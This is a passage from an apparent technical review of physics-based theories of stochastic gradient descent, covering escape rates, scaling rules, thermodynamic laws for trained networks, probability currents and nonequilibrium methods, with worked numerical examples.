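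Mori and colleagues found a replacement for squared-error loss. Because the noise covariance is proportional to L(w), they measured time with a clock that runs at a rate proportional to the current loss. In this new time, the strength of the noise no longer depends on the weights, and the drift −∇L becomes −∇L/L, which is the downhill slope of log L. The weights therefore move like a particle in the landscape of log L, and their escape rate depends on the ratio of the losses at the two points:

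escape rate ∝ [L(saddle)/L(minimum)]^−(B/(ηh) + 1 − n/2)

The saddle is the lowest point on the barrier, h is the curvature at the minimum along the escape path, and n is the number of steep directions.

Suppose two minima have the same barrier height of 0.1, but the loss rises from 0.1 at the minimum to 0.2 at the saddle for one, and from 1.0 to 1.1 for the other. If their curvatures are also the same, the Arrhenius law predicts that SGD takes equally long to escape from each. With η = 0.1, B = 10, h = 10 and n = 2, the exponent in the power-law escape rate is −10. The escape time is then proportional to 2¹⁰ ≈ 1,000 for the lower minimum and 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 for the higher one, so SGD stays about 400 times longer in the lower minimum.

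The formula also gives a reason for SGD to prefer flat minima, because the weights leave a minimum faster when h or n is large. This reason doesn't depend on a Boltzmann distribution. Huang and Deng describe the result as a power-law dependence on the learning rate, but η appears in the exponent, so the wait still grows exponentially with B/η, as in the Arrhenius law.

Mori and colleagues tested the formula on a network with ten hidden neurons, trained to tell even from odd digits until the loss settled near 0.035. They then changed the learning rate and batch size and recorded how long the loss took to exceed various thresholds, averaged over 100 runs. The times followed a power law in the ratio of threshold to starting loss. With the measured curvature of 95.6 and n = 9, the predicted exponents matched the observed ones. They chose n to fit the data, though the curvatures suggest a value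 of about ten. Because it is hard to tell when a network crosses a barrier, they measured how the loss climbs within a valley, not how the network passes from one valley to another. The experiment supports a repaired escape law for squared error near a minimum with a few steep directions. The original law, which divides barrier height by a single temperature, does not work for SGD.

### Are the kicks Gaussian?

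Both escape laws assume that many small kicks carry the weights over the barrier. Some researchers have argued that gradient noise has heavy tails, so very large kicks are far more common than in a Gaussian distribution. They model the noise with Lévy distributions, which have infinite variance. Sums of such kicks do not become Gaussian, and the weights occasionally make long jumps. In this model, the time to leave a valley depends mainly on its width, because a single jump can clear the barrier whatever its height. The covariance C would not exist, so it could not be used to calculate a temperature.

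The evidence for this picture is disputed. Huang and Deng report two other explanations for the heavy tails. One is noise whose strength depends on the weights. The other applies to language models, where the tails may come from Zipf's law, the pattern by which a few words are very common and most are rare, and not from SGD itself. Weight-dependent noise fits the calculation of Mori and colleagues, who assume Gaussian kicks but still obtain a heavy-tailed distribution of weights. For a single weight, the stationary probability is proportional to L(w) to the power −(1 + B/(ηh)). With B/(ηh) = 10, it falls off as 1/|w|²² far from the minimum, too steeply for the tails to matter much, but with B/(ηh) = 1 it falls off only as 1/|w|⁴.

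A heavy-tailed distribution of weights is therefore weak evidence for heavy-tailed kicks. Minibatch noise can't actually have infinite variance, because a finite dataset has finitely many minibatches and each has a finite gradient at given weights. The Lévy picture could still be a good approximation over the range of kicks that occurs in training. If so, heavy tails would affect escape times more than they would affect fluctuations near a minimum.

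### Does the equation match real training?

Li, Tai and E (2018), in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I*, proved that the stochastic equation approximates SGD in the weak sense, meaning that averages over many runs agree but individual paths need not. However, the noise shrinks with the learning rate η. Ankirchner and Perko (2024) point out that gradient flow, which has no noise, already approximates these averages with an error proportional to η over any fixed stretch of training time. Agreement at small learning rates therefore doesn't prove that the noise term is right. Mignacco and Urbani make a related objection to the usual derivation, which lets the learning rate go to zero in the drift but keeps it finite in the noise.

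Engineers use learning rates well above those for which SGD has been proven to approximate a stochastic differential equation. Testing the approximation at these rates by simulating the equation directly takes too much computation for a large network, because the simulation needs tiny steps with very little sampling noise of their own. In *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, Li, Malladi and Arora (2021) introduced a more practical algorithm, SVAG. It replaces each SGD step with ℓ smaller ones and amplifies the minibatch noise so that its variance per unit of training time stays the same. With ℓ = 1 it is ordinary SGD, and as ℓ grows it approaches the stochastic equation. If the results barely change as ℓ increases, the finite step size had little effect on them. Li and colleagues also derived a condition that must hold if the approximation is valid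 and that researchers can check in an actual training run.

*On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) applied the same test to Adam. With a ResNet-50, a common image network, trained on CIFAR-10, runs with ℓ up to 8 stayed close to ordinary Adam in gradient size and total noise. So the equation can describe some realistic training, at least for these two averages, but the runs give little evidence about rare events like escapes.

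### Changing the batch size

The best-known practical use of η/B is the linear scaling rule. Multiplying both the learning rate and the batch size by κ leaves the stochastic equation unchanged, but each step covers κ times as much training time. Training should then follow the same course in 1/κ as many steps, which saves time when many processors can share a large batch. Unequal and position-dependent noise rules out a single temperature, but it doesn't affect this argument, because the same C(w) appears in the equation before and after the change.

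The finite step size limits this rule. For independent minibatches without momentum, the exact variance near a quadratic minimum is ηc/[Bh(2 − ηh)], which depends on η as well as on η/B. Suppose ηh = 0.1 in the steepest direction. Multiplying η and B by 8 raises the variance in that direction by 58%, whereas under the rule it would stay the same. Multiplying them by 20 makes the fluctuations grow without limit. The rule therefore works only while ηh is well below 2 in every direction.

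Huang and Deng add that momentum multiplies the effective temperature by 1/(1 − β), so going from no momentum to β = 0.9 raises it tenfold at the same η/B. They also note that for very large batches, the noise matters less than another effect of finite steps. Full-data training with steps of size η behaves approximately like gradient flow on L + (η/4)|∇L|², which penalizes steep regions. The penalty's coefficient depends only on η, so raising the learning rate and batch size together strengthens it.

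Adam needs a different rule because it divides each component of the gradient by a running estimate of that component's typical size. When noise dominates the gradient, this size is proportional to 1/√B, so a batch κ times as large makes Adam's steps √κ times as long for the same gradient. Making each step cover κ times as much training time then requires raising η by a factor of only √κ. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* derives this square-root rule from stochastic equations for Adam and RMSprop, together with changes to the settings that control the running averages. The noise level in these methods depends on η/√B, so η/B is the wrong temperature even as a rough guide.

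Adam's rescaling also brings the temperatures closer together. If noise dominates and each weight has its own curvature and independent noise, dividing by the size of the noise makes the temperature proportional to √c instead of c. With C = H, curvatures of 10 and 0.1 give temperatures that differ by a factor of 10, compared with 100 under SGD.

*Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) disputes part of the square-root derivation. For RMSprop, the rule leaves the differential equation unchanged but alters the starting value of one of its variables, so the solution may change. This objection is probably less serious for long runs, since the starting value has less effect on a running average over time. The paper warns against deriving scaling rules from the equation alone, and instead looks for changes to η and B that preserve the loss at the end of training. For SGD, this again gives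 the linear rule.

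## Thermodynamic laws tested on trained networks

Thermodynamics relates bulk properties of matter, such as temperature, pressure and volume, without describing individual particles. Physicists worked out its main laws before they agreed that atoms exist, so the laws don't depend on a particular theory of how particles move. They might therefore hold for a network's weights even though minibatch noise differs from thermal noise. Two studies led by Ildus Sadrtdinov tested this idea in 2025.

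### Temperature as loss per unit of entropy

A physical system at a fixed temperature and volume does not simply settle into its state of lowest energy. It minimizes the free energy

F = U − TS

where U is the average energy and S is the entropy, which measures how widely the system spreads over its possible states. Of all probability distributions, the Boltzmann distribution has the lowest F. At T = 0 only the energy matters, and at higher temperatures the system accepts more energy in return for more entropy.

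Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, proposed that SGD with a fixed learning rate also minimizes F. U is the average training loss and S is the entropy of the distribution of weights, both measured after the loss has leveled off. They used the general physics definition T = dU/dS rather than calculating T from η/B. Raising the learning rate slightly increases both the loss and the entropy, and T is the increase in loss divided by the increase in entropy. If the loss rises by 0.02 and the entropy by 100, T is 0.0002.

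The researchers trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 28 learning rates between 0.00001 and 1. A small version had 8 channels and a large one 64, and each run took 1.6 million steps with a batch size of 128. The networks were scale-invariant, which means multiplying all the trained weights by the same positive number leaves the output unchanged. Many modern networks are nearly scale-invariant because their normalization layers rescale the signals passing through. The length of the weight vector still affects training, since a step of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one. To remove this effect, the researchers moved the weights back to a sphere of radius 1 after every step.

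Entropy is hard to measure in high dimensions because an accurate estimate would need an impossibly large number of samples. Sadrtdinov and colleagues took 1,000 weight vectors from a stretch of the training path, linked each to its 50 nearest neighbors and added up the lengths of the links. Longer links mean the weights are more spread out, so the estimated entropy is higher. The estimate contains an unknown constant, which cancels when calculating the change in entropy, dS, but it may have other biases that do not cancel.

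In the small network, temperature rose steadily for learning rates from 0.00018 to 0.010. Runs below this range had not settled, and at much higher rates the weights moved almost at random over the sphere. The large network behaved similarly between 0.0010 and 0.0052. At lower rates, however, its loss and entropy kept falling, and dU/dS, computed from the changes during each run, decayed toward zero. The same pattern appeared with a ResNet-18, a larger image network, and with CIFAR-100, a dataset with more categories.

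The temperature falls because the noise disappears when a network fits every example, as in Mignacco and Urbani's one-layer network. Sadrtdinov and colleagues illustrate this with a point moving on a sphere. Each training example is a great circle, like the equator, and its loss is the squared distance from the point to the plane of the circle. Two great circles always cross, and where they cross, both losses and both gradients are zero. With two examples, SGD with a batch size of one converged to a crossing. With three, the point kept fluctuating, because three great circles generally have no point in common and some example always pulls the point away.

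Near a perfect fit, the gradients of single examples should shrink in proportion to the full gradient, because both are proportional to the distance from the minimum. In the large, 64-channel network they shrank more slowly, roughly as the full gradient to the power 0.78. The exponent approached 1 when the researchers used fewer training images. Because the large network departed from proportionality, its temperature might have leveled off above zero in a much longer run.

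### How much the free-energy test can detect

Setting T = dU/dS at a given learning rate guarantees that F, plotted against the learning rate, is flat at that point. Sadrtdinov and colleagues acknowledge this and consider the real tests to be whether a suitable T exists and whether it rises steadily with the learning rate. The flat point is a minimum if T rises with the learning rate and a maximum if T falls.

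A system without a single temperature can pass these tests. In a quadratic valley with n directions, a direction with noise strength c has temperature ηc/(2B) under SGD. The average loss above the minimum is then proportional to η, and the entropy is (n/2) · log η plus a constant, so dU/dS equals the average of the n temperatures. For the steep and flat directions in the earlier example, with temperatures of 0.005 and 0.00005, this average is T ≈ 0.0025. T is proportional to η, and F has its minimum at the right learning rate.

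The weights in this example are still not in equilibrium, because a Boltzmann distribution with T ≈ 0.0025 would have a lower F than the distribution that SGD produces. The test does not detect this because it compares each distribution only with those from other learning rates. So dU/dS can summarize the tradeoff between loss and entropy in SGD under many kinds of noise, but we can't infer from it how likely the weights are to end up in one valley rather than another.

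### An ideal-gas law for weights

A gas also has a pressure and a volume. In *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics…*, Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025) looked for counterparts to both in training. They again used scale-invariant networks, but let the length r of the weight vector change and added weight decay of strength λ.

Moving along the weight vector does not change the loss of such a network, so the gradient is always perpendicular to the vector. By Pythagoras's theorem, each gradient step then makes the vector a little longer. The gradient also shrinks as 1/r. Let d be the number of weights, and let σ² be the variance of the minibatch noise in each of the d − 1 perpendicular directions when r = 1. The noise then adds η²σ²(d − 1)/r² to r² at each step, on average. Weight decay shortens the vector by a fraction ηλ,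 which removes about 2ηλr². The length settles where the two effects cancel:

λr² = (d − 1) · ησ²/(2r²)

The direction of the vector changes as if the learning rate were η/r². If the noise is equally strong in all perpendicular directions, the direction settles into a Boltzmann distribution with temperature T = ησ²/(2r²). The balance therefore says that λr² = (d − 1)T. Calling λ the pressure p and r²/2 the volume V gives the law for an ideal gas:

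pV = RT, with R = (d − 1)/2

Stronger weight decay shrinks the weights, as higher pressure compresses a gas. The researchers defined volume as r²/2, where r is the length of the weight vector, instead of using the geometric size of the sphere, which grows as r to the power d − 1. They chose r²/2 because the Gibbs energy, G = U − TS + pV, then has its minimum at the length where the weights settle. A physical system at fixed temperature and pressure also minimizes its Gibbs energy.

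A network's weights interact strongly through the loss, unlike the molecules of an ideal gas, which do not interact. The ideal gas law can still hold because the loss depends only on the direction of the weight vector, and the law concerns its length.

Sadrtdinov and colleagues derived four checks and ran them first on a simulated function of three variables, with artificial noise of equal strength in all directions, and then on real networks.

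| Check | Simulation with equal noise | Real networks |
|---|---|---|
| The weight vector settles at the predicted length | Passed | Passed, except at large η and λ |
| The stationary state minimizes the free energy or Gibbs energy | Passed | Could not be run |
| Entropy responds to η and λ as a Maxwell relation requires | Passed | Passed with errors that varied by network |
| Entropy stays constant along an adiabatic path, on which no heat enters or leaves | Passed | Could not be run |

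Two checks were impossible because real gradient noise is stronger in some directions than in others. With such noise, the weights settle into a distribution of the form exp(−Φ/T), where the potential Φ depends on the noise as well as the loss. Φ has no known formula for these networks (the next section explains where it comes from), so nobody can calculate the energy U that the theory needs, or the heat, which depends on U.

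The errors in length at large η and λ arise because the continuous equation omits the full-data gradient's contribution to the length. Adding that contribution brought the predictions closer to the measurements.

### The Maxwell relation without thermodynamics

Maxwell relations let physicists infer changes in entropy, which they can't measure directly, from changes in quantities such as volume. For these networks the relation is

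∂S/∂log η − ∂S/∂log λ = (d − 1)/2

Sadrtdinov and colleagues tested the relation on a narrow ResNet-18 with 43,692 weights, trained on CIFAR-10 for a million steps at each setting. Their entropy estimates were noisy, so they fitted a smooth quadratic surface to them and took the slopes from the surface. The two sides of the relation then differed by at most 3.0%. The largest error for the same network on CIFAR-100 was 5.6%. For a small convolutional network, the largest errors were 17.6% on CIFAR-10 and 23.3% on CIFAR-100, with average errors of 6.1% and 12.3%.

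The noise strength σ² varied with the settings, mainly with the product ηλ, whereas the theory treats it as constant. The researchers calculated the temperature T from the measured values. At λ = 0.1, T fell as the learning rate η rose from 0.1 to about 0.3, then increased at higher learning rates. They suggest that a real gas, whose molecules interact, might be a better comparison.

Scale invariance alone is enough to produce the Maxwell relation, which has been presented as evidence for the thermodynamic view. Suppose we double every weight, multiply the learning rate η by 4 and divide the weight decay coefficient λ by 4. The gradient at the doubled weights is half as large, so the gradient step is twice as long. The product ηλ is unchanged, so weight decay still removes the same fraction of the weight vector. If the original and rescaled runs use the same minibatches, the rescaled weights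 are exactly twice the original weights at every step.

The stationary distribution is therefore stretched by a factor of 2 in d − 1 directions and otherwise unchanged, which raises the entropy by (d − 1) · log 2. Log η has risen by 2 log 2, and log λ has fallen by the same amount. The same argument with a very small stretch gives the Maxwell relation. The argument requires only that the network is scale-invariant and has settled into a distribution that does not depend on its starting weights. It doesn't require equal noise, a constant σ², small steps or a Boltzmann distribution.

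The 3% figure therefore measures how well the researchers estimated entropy and how fully the runs had settled. It is weak evidence about whether the noise acts like heat. A second ResNet-18 is a slightly harder test, because 1,600 of its 176,152 weights were not scale-invariant. The largest error was 8.6%, and the weight vector was consistently longer than predicted.

The gas law still holds when the noise is unequal, because the balance of lengths depends only on the total noise. However, T is then just an average noise strength, and it no longer determines the probability of each weight setting from its loss. The claim that SGD minimizes a free energy built from the training loss therefore does not hold in this case. Replacing the loss with Φ would fix the claim in principle, but researchers can't yet calculate Φ for the networks they want to study.

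A perfect fit causes a different problem, because it removes the noise that keeps the weight vector long. When Sadrtdinov and colleagues trained a wide ResNet-18 with low effective learning rates (η/r² held constant), the noise kept fading and the vector eventually began to shrink, so such a run has no stationary volume. With an ordinary fixed η, shrinking also raises η/r², which can make training unstable.

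The two studies share four authors, use the same kinds of networks, and define temperature differently, so neither is an independent replication of the other. *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) also reports that training minimizes a free energy, but this doesn't confirm the other free-energy claim, because its entropy measures how closely the loss landscapes of different data samples agree. That entropy rises during training, while the entropy of the weights fell in the overparameterized networks at low learning rates.

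### Cooling a language model

Engineers usually stop training a language model while its loss is still falling, so the weights as a whole have no stationary distribution. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by assuming that the loss landscape resembles a river valley, where the weights bounce quickly between steep walls while drifting slowly along a nearly flat river. The bouncing can reach equilibrium even though the drift continues, much as gas in a cylinder stays in equilibrium while a piston moves slowly.

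In their model, the noise adds an average of ησ²/4 to the loss in each steep direction under SGD, where σ² is now the noise variance in that direction. The curvature cancels, as stiffness does in the equipartition theorem of physics, by which every vibrating part of a system in equilibrium has the same average energy however stiff its spring is. The match requires equal noise in every direction. If steeper directions have more noise, as measurements on image networks suggest, they also contribute more to the loss.

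Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights, for 10,000 steps with Adam. They kept the learning rate at 0.0006 for most of the run and lowered it over the last 1,000 steps to a final value η_min, which they varied. For larger values of η_min, the final validation loss, measured on text outside the training data, followed a straight line:

loss = 3.145 + 110 · η_min

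The straight line is consistent with the theory but does not test equipartition, because unequal contributions also add up to a straight line if each is proportional to η. From the slope, Liu and colleagues estimate that about 5 million directions, or 4% of the total, are steep. This estimate assumes equal noise and uses a formula for a simplified version of Adam without momentum.

The loss was lowest at η_min ≈ 0.00005 and rose again below it. Liu and colleagues explain that the learning rate sets the speed of training as well as its temperature, so lowering it too fast leaves the weights stranded on the valley walls. For SGD in a valley of curvature a, they calculate that the best schedule immediately halves the learning rate and then lowers it gradually:

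η(t) = (η/2)/(1 + t/t_h), with t_h = 2/(aη)

The equilibrium formula fails during fast cooling, but the paper's equation for the changing width of the distribution still applies and can be used instead, provided the landscape has the assumed shape.

Support for the river-valley shape comes partly from a toy model. *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (2026) reports that Wen and colleagues proposed the shape for language models and studied a model that predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from the one before. According to *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026), they proved that the toy model's loss is steeper in directions associated with less predictable tokens. Another thermodynamic account, *Mpemba Effect in Large-Language Model Training Dynamics* (2025), assumes the same landscape.

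## Steady states that are not equilibrium

Even an exact formula for Φ, the potential that replaces the training loss when minibatch noise is unequal, would not fully describe SGD, because the weights can circulate while their distribution stays the same, like the particle on the ring. Physicists call this a nonequilibrium steady state. Equilibrium methods assume that nothing circulates, so a theorist needs to know whether the weights circulate, and how strongly, before applying these methods to SGD.

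### Probability currents

The probability current J(θ) is the net flow of probability past a point θ in weight space. If the noise is constant, the stochastic equation for SGD reads

dθ = −∇L dt + √(2D) dW

where the matrix D = ηC/(2B) takes the place of the temperature. As with the particle in a liquid, the slope and the kicks each contribute to the current:

J = −p∇L − D∇p

Detailed balance requires J to be zero everywhere. At any point where J is nonzero, J/p is the average velocity of the weights as they pass through that point.

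Near a quadratic minimum, L = ½θᵀHθ and the stationary distribution is a Gaussian whose covariance Σ satisfies HΣ + ΣH = 2D. For a Gaussian, ∇p = −Σ⁻¹θp, so the average velocity is

v(θ) = (DΣ⁻¹ − H)θ

The current vanishes everywhere only if Σ = H⁻¹D. A covariance matrix is symmetric, so H⁻¹D must equal its transpose DH⁻¹, which means HD = DH. Conversely, if D and H commute, Σ = H⁻¹D solves the equation for the covariance and the current is zero. Detailed balance therefore holds exactly when the noise and the curvature share principal directions.

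Take two weights with curvatures 1 and 4, so that H = diag(1, 4). Let D have 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 off it, so the kicks are equally strong in both directions but tend to have the same sign. The upper right entry of HD is 0.5 and that of DH is 2, so the matrices do not commute. Each entry of Σ is 2D_ij/(h_i + h_j), which gives variances of 1 and 0.25 and a covariance of 0.2. The average velocity is then

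v₁ = −0.29θ₁ + 1.43θ₂
v₂ = −0.36θ₁ + 0.29θ₂

This flow runs clockwise around ellipses at about 0.65 radians per unit time, so one lap takes 9.6 units. The laps would not be visible in a single path, because the pull toward the minimum makes the weights' position nearly uncorrelated with their earlier position within about one unit of time. Doubling η/B doubles both D and Σ and leaves v unchanged, so stronger noise makes the ellipses larger but does not change the lap time.

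Noise can be stronger in one direction than another without making the weights circulate. With D = diag(1, 4), the noise is four times as strong in the steep direction as in the other, but D and H commute, so the current is zero. The weights are in detailed balance with respect to Φ, although their distribution is not a Boltzmann distribution of the loss at any temperature.

Currents vanish in this way only in special cases. Outside a quadratic valley, the principal directions of H usually change from place to place, and constant noise can match all of them only if it is equally strong in every direction. The noise may also vary in strength with position. In the approximation of Mori and colleagues, C ≈ 2L(w)H, the noise shares the principal directions of H throughout a quadratic valley but weakens toward the bottom. The current would then be zero only if θ/L were the gradient of some function,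 which requires all the curvatures to be equal. Currents should therefore be common in networks, but their size is an open question.

### Closed loops in weight space

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, made the strongest claim about these currents. They assumed that SGD has a unique stationary distribution p and defined Φ as −(η/2B) · log p. They then split the gradient into a part that comes from Φ and the noise, and a leftover force that they assumed has zero divergence, so it neither concentrates nor dilutes probability. Under these assumptions, SGD lowers a free energy in which Φ replaces the loss. Φ equals the loss only if the noise is uniform.

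In the two-weight example, the loss is 0.5θ₁² + 2θ₂², whereas Φ at temperature one is 0.60θ₁² − 0.95θ₁θ₂ + 2.38θ₂². The contours of Φ are tilted ellipses, and the average flow follows them. Chaudhari and Soatto concluded that the most likely paths of SGD are closed loops.

They supported this with measurements on small networks. In networks with roughly 20,000 weights, trained on handwritten digits or small photographs, the rank of the noise matrix was only 0.3% to 2% of its dimension, so most directions had practically no noise. Its eigenvalues were almost the same after 20%, 40% and 100% of training. To look for loops, they trained a network with 16 hidden neurons for 100,000 epochs on digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels and saved the weights after every epoch. The changes in the weights had extra power at low frequencies, without sharp peaks, and the weights stayed correlated over long stretches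 of training.

The noise measurement is convincing, but the evidence for loops is weak. In the two-weight example, the correlation of each weight with its own past decays without oscillating, even though the weights circulate, so a frequency analysis of single weights would miss the current. Slow drift produces low-frequency power and long correlations without any loop, and the network may well have been drifting, since the full-data gradient fell by about a factor of three during the run. Chaudhari and Soatto also present an example in which the weights circle a saddle point, but they added the rotation to the drift term by hand and kept the noise uniform. That example illustrates what a strong current would do, but it gives no estimate of the currents in a real network.

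They also suggested that the currents help networks generalize to new data, because small batches and high learning rates improve generalization and push SGD further from equilibrium. But a higher η/B also strengthens the ordinary random motion, so this correlation cannot separate the effect of the currents from that of the random motion. Huang and Deng report a related argument that currents keep the weights from freezing in isolated regions.

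### Motion after the loss has settled

A network's parameters keep changing long after its performance has stopped improving. In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) took five standard image networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and trained them for ten more epochs. The steps stayed about the same length, while the squared distance from the starting point grew as k^c, where k is the number of steps. An ordinary random walk has c = 1, and growth with any other exponent is called anomalous diffusion.

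They attribute this to inertia, which the weights gain from momentum and finite steps. In their equation, the weights have mass η(1 + β)/2 and friction 1 − β, where β is the momentum, so the weights behave like a damped spring along each principal direction of H. They oscillate along a direction if its curvature exceeds (1 − β)²/[2η(1 + β)], which is about 26 for the default settings of β = 0.9 and η = 0.0001. Oscillation brings the weights back toward earlier positions, which lowers c. Along directions below the threshold, the weights tend to keep moving the same way for a while, which raises c. This explains the surprising finding that higher learning rates gave a ResNet-18 a smaller c, so the distance grew more slowly with the number of steps.

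Kunin and colleagues tracked the ResNet-18's weights along the direction of highest curvature and the direction of thirtieth-highest, which had about a sixth as much. The weights spread equally far in both, as they should if C is proportional to H. Plots of the weights' positions against their velocities showed noisy clockwise rotation, at a different rate in each direction.

These rotations do not establish that SGD is out of equilibrium. A mass on a spring in a warm liquid is in equilibrium, yet it rotates in the same way in a plot of position against velocity. When physicists reverse a path in time, they also reverse the velocities, and by that standard the mass obeys detailed balance. Kunin and colleagues also assume that the noise commutes with H, which rules out the circulation among weights in the two-weight example. However, their theory is evidence against closed loops, because a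 path made of many oscillations closes only if the ratios of their frequencies are rational, which is very unlikely for the many unrelated curvatures of a real network.

### Training that stops early

If the loss curves upward in every direction, the weights cannot keep moving farther from their starting point forever. When that distance does keep growing, it is a sign that some directions have not settled, and in ordinary training many never do. Even without probability currents, this would rule out a theory that needs a stationary distribution of all the weights.

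Ignashin and colleagues compared steep and flat directions in small language models. They started 50 copies of a model with 6.6 million weights from the same point and trained them on different random minibatches. In the 20 steepest directions, the spread among the copies leveled off at a value proportional to the learning rate η and nearly independent of curvature. In a smaller model, for which they could compute the whole curvature matrix, the copies were still spreading along the nearly flat directions when the experiment ended. They conclude that these directions have no stationary distribution. However, by their own formula, any upward curvature h eventually stops the spread, though only after about 1/(2ηh) steps. With η = 0.01 and h = 0.0001, that is 500,000 steps.

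Engineers rarely keep the learning rate constant for that long. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) trains a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a typical schedule, with a learning rate of 0.1 for 100 epochs, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 after that. With a batch size of 128, the middle stage lasts about 19,500 steps. In any direction where the loss is flat, only the weight decay of 0.0005 pulls the weights back. With the momentum of 0.9 used there, the weights need about 20,000 steps to lose most of their dependence on their values at the start of the stage, so the learning rate drops again before they have settled in those directions.

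Large language models are further from a steady state, because they are trained on much of their data only once or a few times and their loss is still falling when training ends. But a single pass simplifies the noise, because fresh examples make the noise in each update independent and there is no fixed dataset for the model to fit perfectly.

The weights may drift along some directions for as long as training continues. In their digit network, Feng and Tu found steady movement along one direction after the loss had nearly stopped falling, while movement along the others looked like a random walk. The steady movement widened the gap between the output for the correct digit and the other outputs. Widening this gap always lowers the cross-entropy loss, so the weights keep moving, but more slowly as the loss falls.

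A stationary formula can still describe the directions that settle quickly. If the weights start at the bottom of a valley, their variance along a direction of curvature h reaches a fraction 1 − exp(−2ηhn) of its final value after n steps of plain SGD with a small learning rate η. A direction with ηhn = 3 has reached 99.8% of that value, and one with ηhn = 0.1 only 18%. Restricting the theory to steep directions fixes its predictions about fluctuations there, but Φ still cannot describe all the weights, because their positions in flat directions depend on the initial weights and the schedule. Chaudhari and Soatto acknowledge that real training lasts only a few epochs. They hope that SGD converges quickly under typical conditions, but the proof they cite concerns Langevin training, in which researchers add uniform noise.

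### Methods that do not assume equilibrium

The Fokker–Planck equation gives the distribution of the weights and its probability currents at every moment, even if the distribution never settles. But the equation has one dimension per weight, so a grid with 100 points per weight needs a million values for three weights and 10²⁰ for ten. Near a quadratic minimum, the mean and covariance are enough to describe the distribution, but the covariance matrix for a network with 124 million weights has about 10¹⁶ entries. Researchers therefore study small networks or a few dozen directions in weight space.

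The usual equation also assumes small steps. Ignashin and colleagues derived a version for finite steps, with an extra term that depends on the square of the full-data gradient. The term matters most when the curvature differs between minibatches. Suppose that η = 0.1 and that the curvature of one weight's loss has mean 10 and variance 150 across minibatches. The usual equation predicts that the weight's spread stays finite, because the variance is below 200. In actual SGD the limit is 100, so the spread grows exponentially. Adding the missing term to the Langevin equation gives the correct limit.

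Both versions require independent kicks, so neither strictly applies when engineers reshuffle the data once per epoch. *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (2023) argues that no result based on diffusion covers this kind of training.

Stochastic thermodynamics summarizes the currents in one number, the entropy production. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probability of a path taken by the weights and the probability of the same path in reverse. *Broken detailed balance and entropy production in the human brain* (2020) gives the equivalent definition for a system that jumps between states, and notes that the quantity is zero under detailed balance. In the two-weight example, the rate is the average of vᵀD⁻¹v, which is 0.6 per unit time. Over ten units, about one lap, the average logarithm is 6, so a typical path is roughly 400 times as likely as its reverse,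 and an observer could tell whether a recording of the weights was running forward or backward even though no loop is visible.

Researchers have mostly calculated entropy production for idealized training and rarely tried to measure it in networks. One obstacle is that a single SGD step usually cannot be reversed by another single step. In the example with two opposed parabolas and η = 0.1, the weight can move from 0 to 0.1, but from there it can reach only 0.19 or −0.01. The step back to 0 has probability zero, so the entropy production is infinite. A noise matrix with very low rank causes a similar problem, because D then has no inverse. Grouping the weights into coarse states would avoid the infinite value, but ten bins in each of six directions already give a million states, and the method requires the probabilities of jumps between them.

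*Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* (2026) analyzes noisy updates and, after rescaling, derives a potential (η/4)|U|² in the limit of very weak noise, where U is the update direction. If U is the full-data gradient, this potential is the same penalty on steep regions that finite steps produce in full-data training. *Speed Limits for Deep Learning* (2023) likewise finds that, at low noise, the average squared length of the gradient dominates entropy production. High entropy production early in training may therefore reflect only the falling loss. To detect a steady current, researchers would have to measure after the weights have settled.

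Dynamical mean-field theory gives up the individual weights and follows a single representative neuron. Physicists developed it for disordered magnets and similar systems. In schematic form, a variable x of this neuron, such as its total input, obeys

dx/dt = F(x) + ∫₀ᵗ M(t, s) x(s) ds + ξ(t)

F is the direct force. The integral represents memory, because the neuron affected the rest of the network at earlier times s and the network now acts back on it. The random force ξ stands for all the other neurons, and its values at different times are correlated. Nobody knows M or these correlations in advance, so theorists guess them, simulate many copies of the neuron, calculate new values from the averages, and repeat until the new values match the old ones. The solution gives the loss and the correlations between any two times, from the first step onward, and does not require a stationary state.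 Mignacco and Urbani obtained their effective temperatures from equations of this kind.

The equations are exact only as the network becomes infinitely wide or, in models like Mignacco and Urbani's, as the numbers of weights and examples grow together. Theorists also often need artificial data with simple statistics. The calculation is large because a function of two times has 100 million values for a run of 10,000 steps. In a deep network trained on fixed data, the correlations also depend on pairs of examples, so 1,000 examples and 1,000 steps give 10¹² values per layer. Huang and Deng list networks of realistic width and a unified treatment of modern architectures among the open problems.

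Urbani (2024), in *Statistical physics of complex systems*, compares SGD to active and driven systems, which a constant supply of energy keeps out of equilibrium. He also doubts that solving the dynamics of gradient descent is enough. For example, people who pack spheres as tightly as possible rarely use pure gradient descent, and the algorithms they prefer are hard to analyze. He argues that even a complete solution for one algorithm would not explain the properties that the packings share regardless of the algorithm.

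## Equilibrium theory as a predictor of SGD-trained networks

Theories that follow training from the first step take a lot of computation to solve and are exact only for idealized networks. Many physicists therefore keep using equilibrium methods, even for networks that never reach equilibrium. They can argue that a theory may predict how a trained network behaves without describing how training produced that behavior.

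### Ringel's case for starting with equilibrium

In his Oxford lecture *Field theory approach to DNNs, a potential common language* (Ringel, 2025), the Hebrew University physicist Zohar Ringel gives five reasons for trying to understand equilibrium first. Among them are that nonequilibrium physics is extremely hard, that much of the equilibrium formalism can later be extended to dynamics, and that equilibrium corresponds to Bayesian learning, which he calls a holy grail of inference. These are good reasons to do the equilibrium calculation, but they are not evidence that its results are correct for SGD-trained networks.

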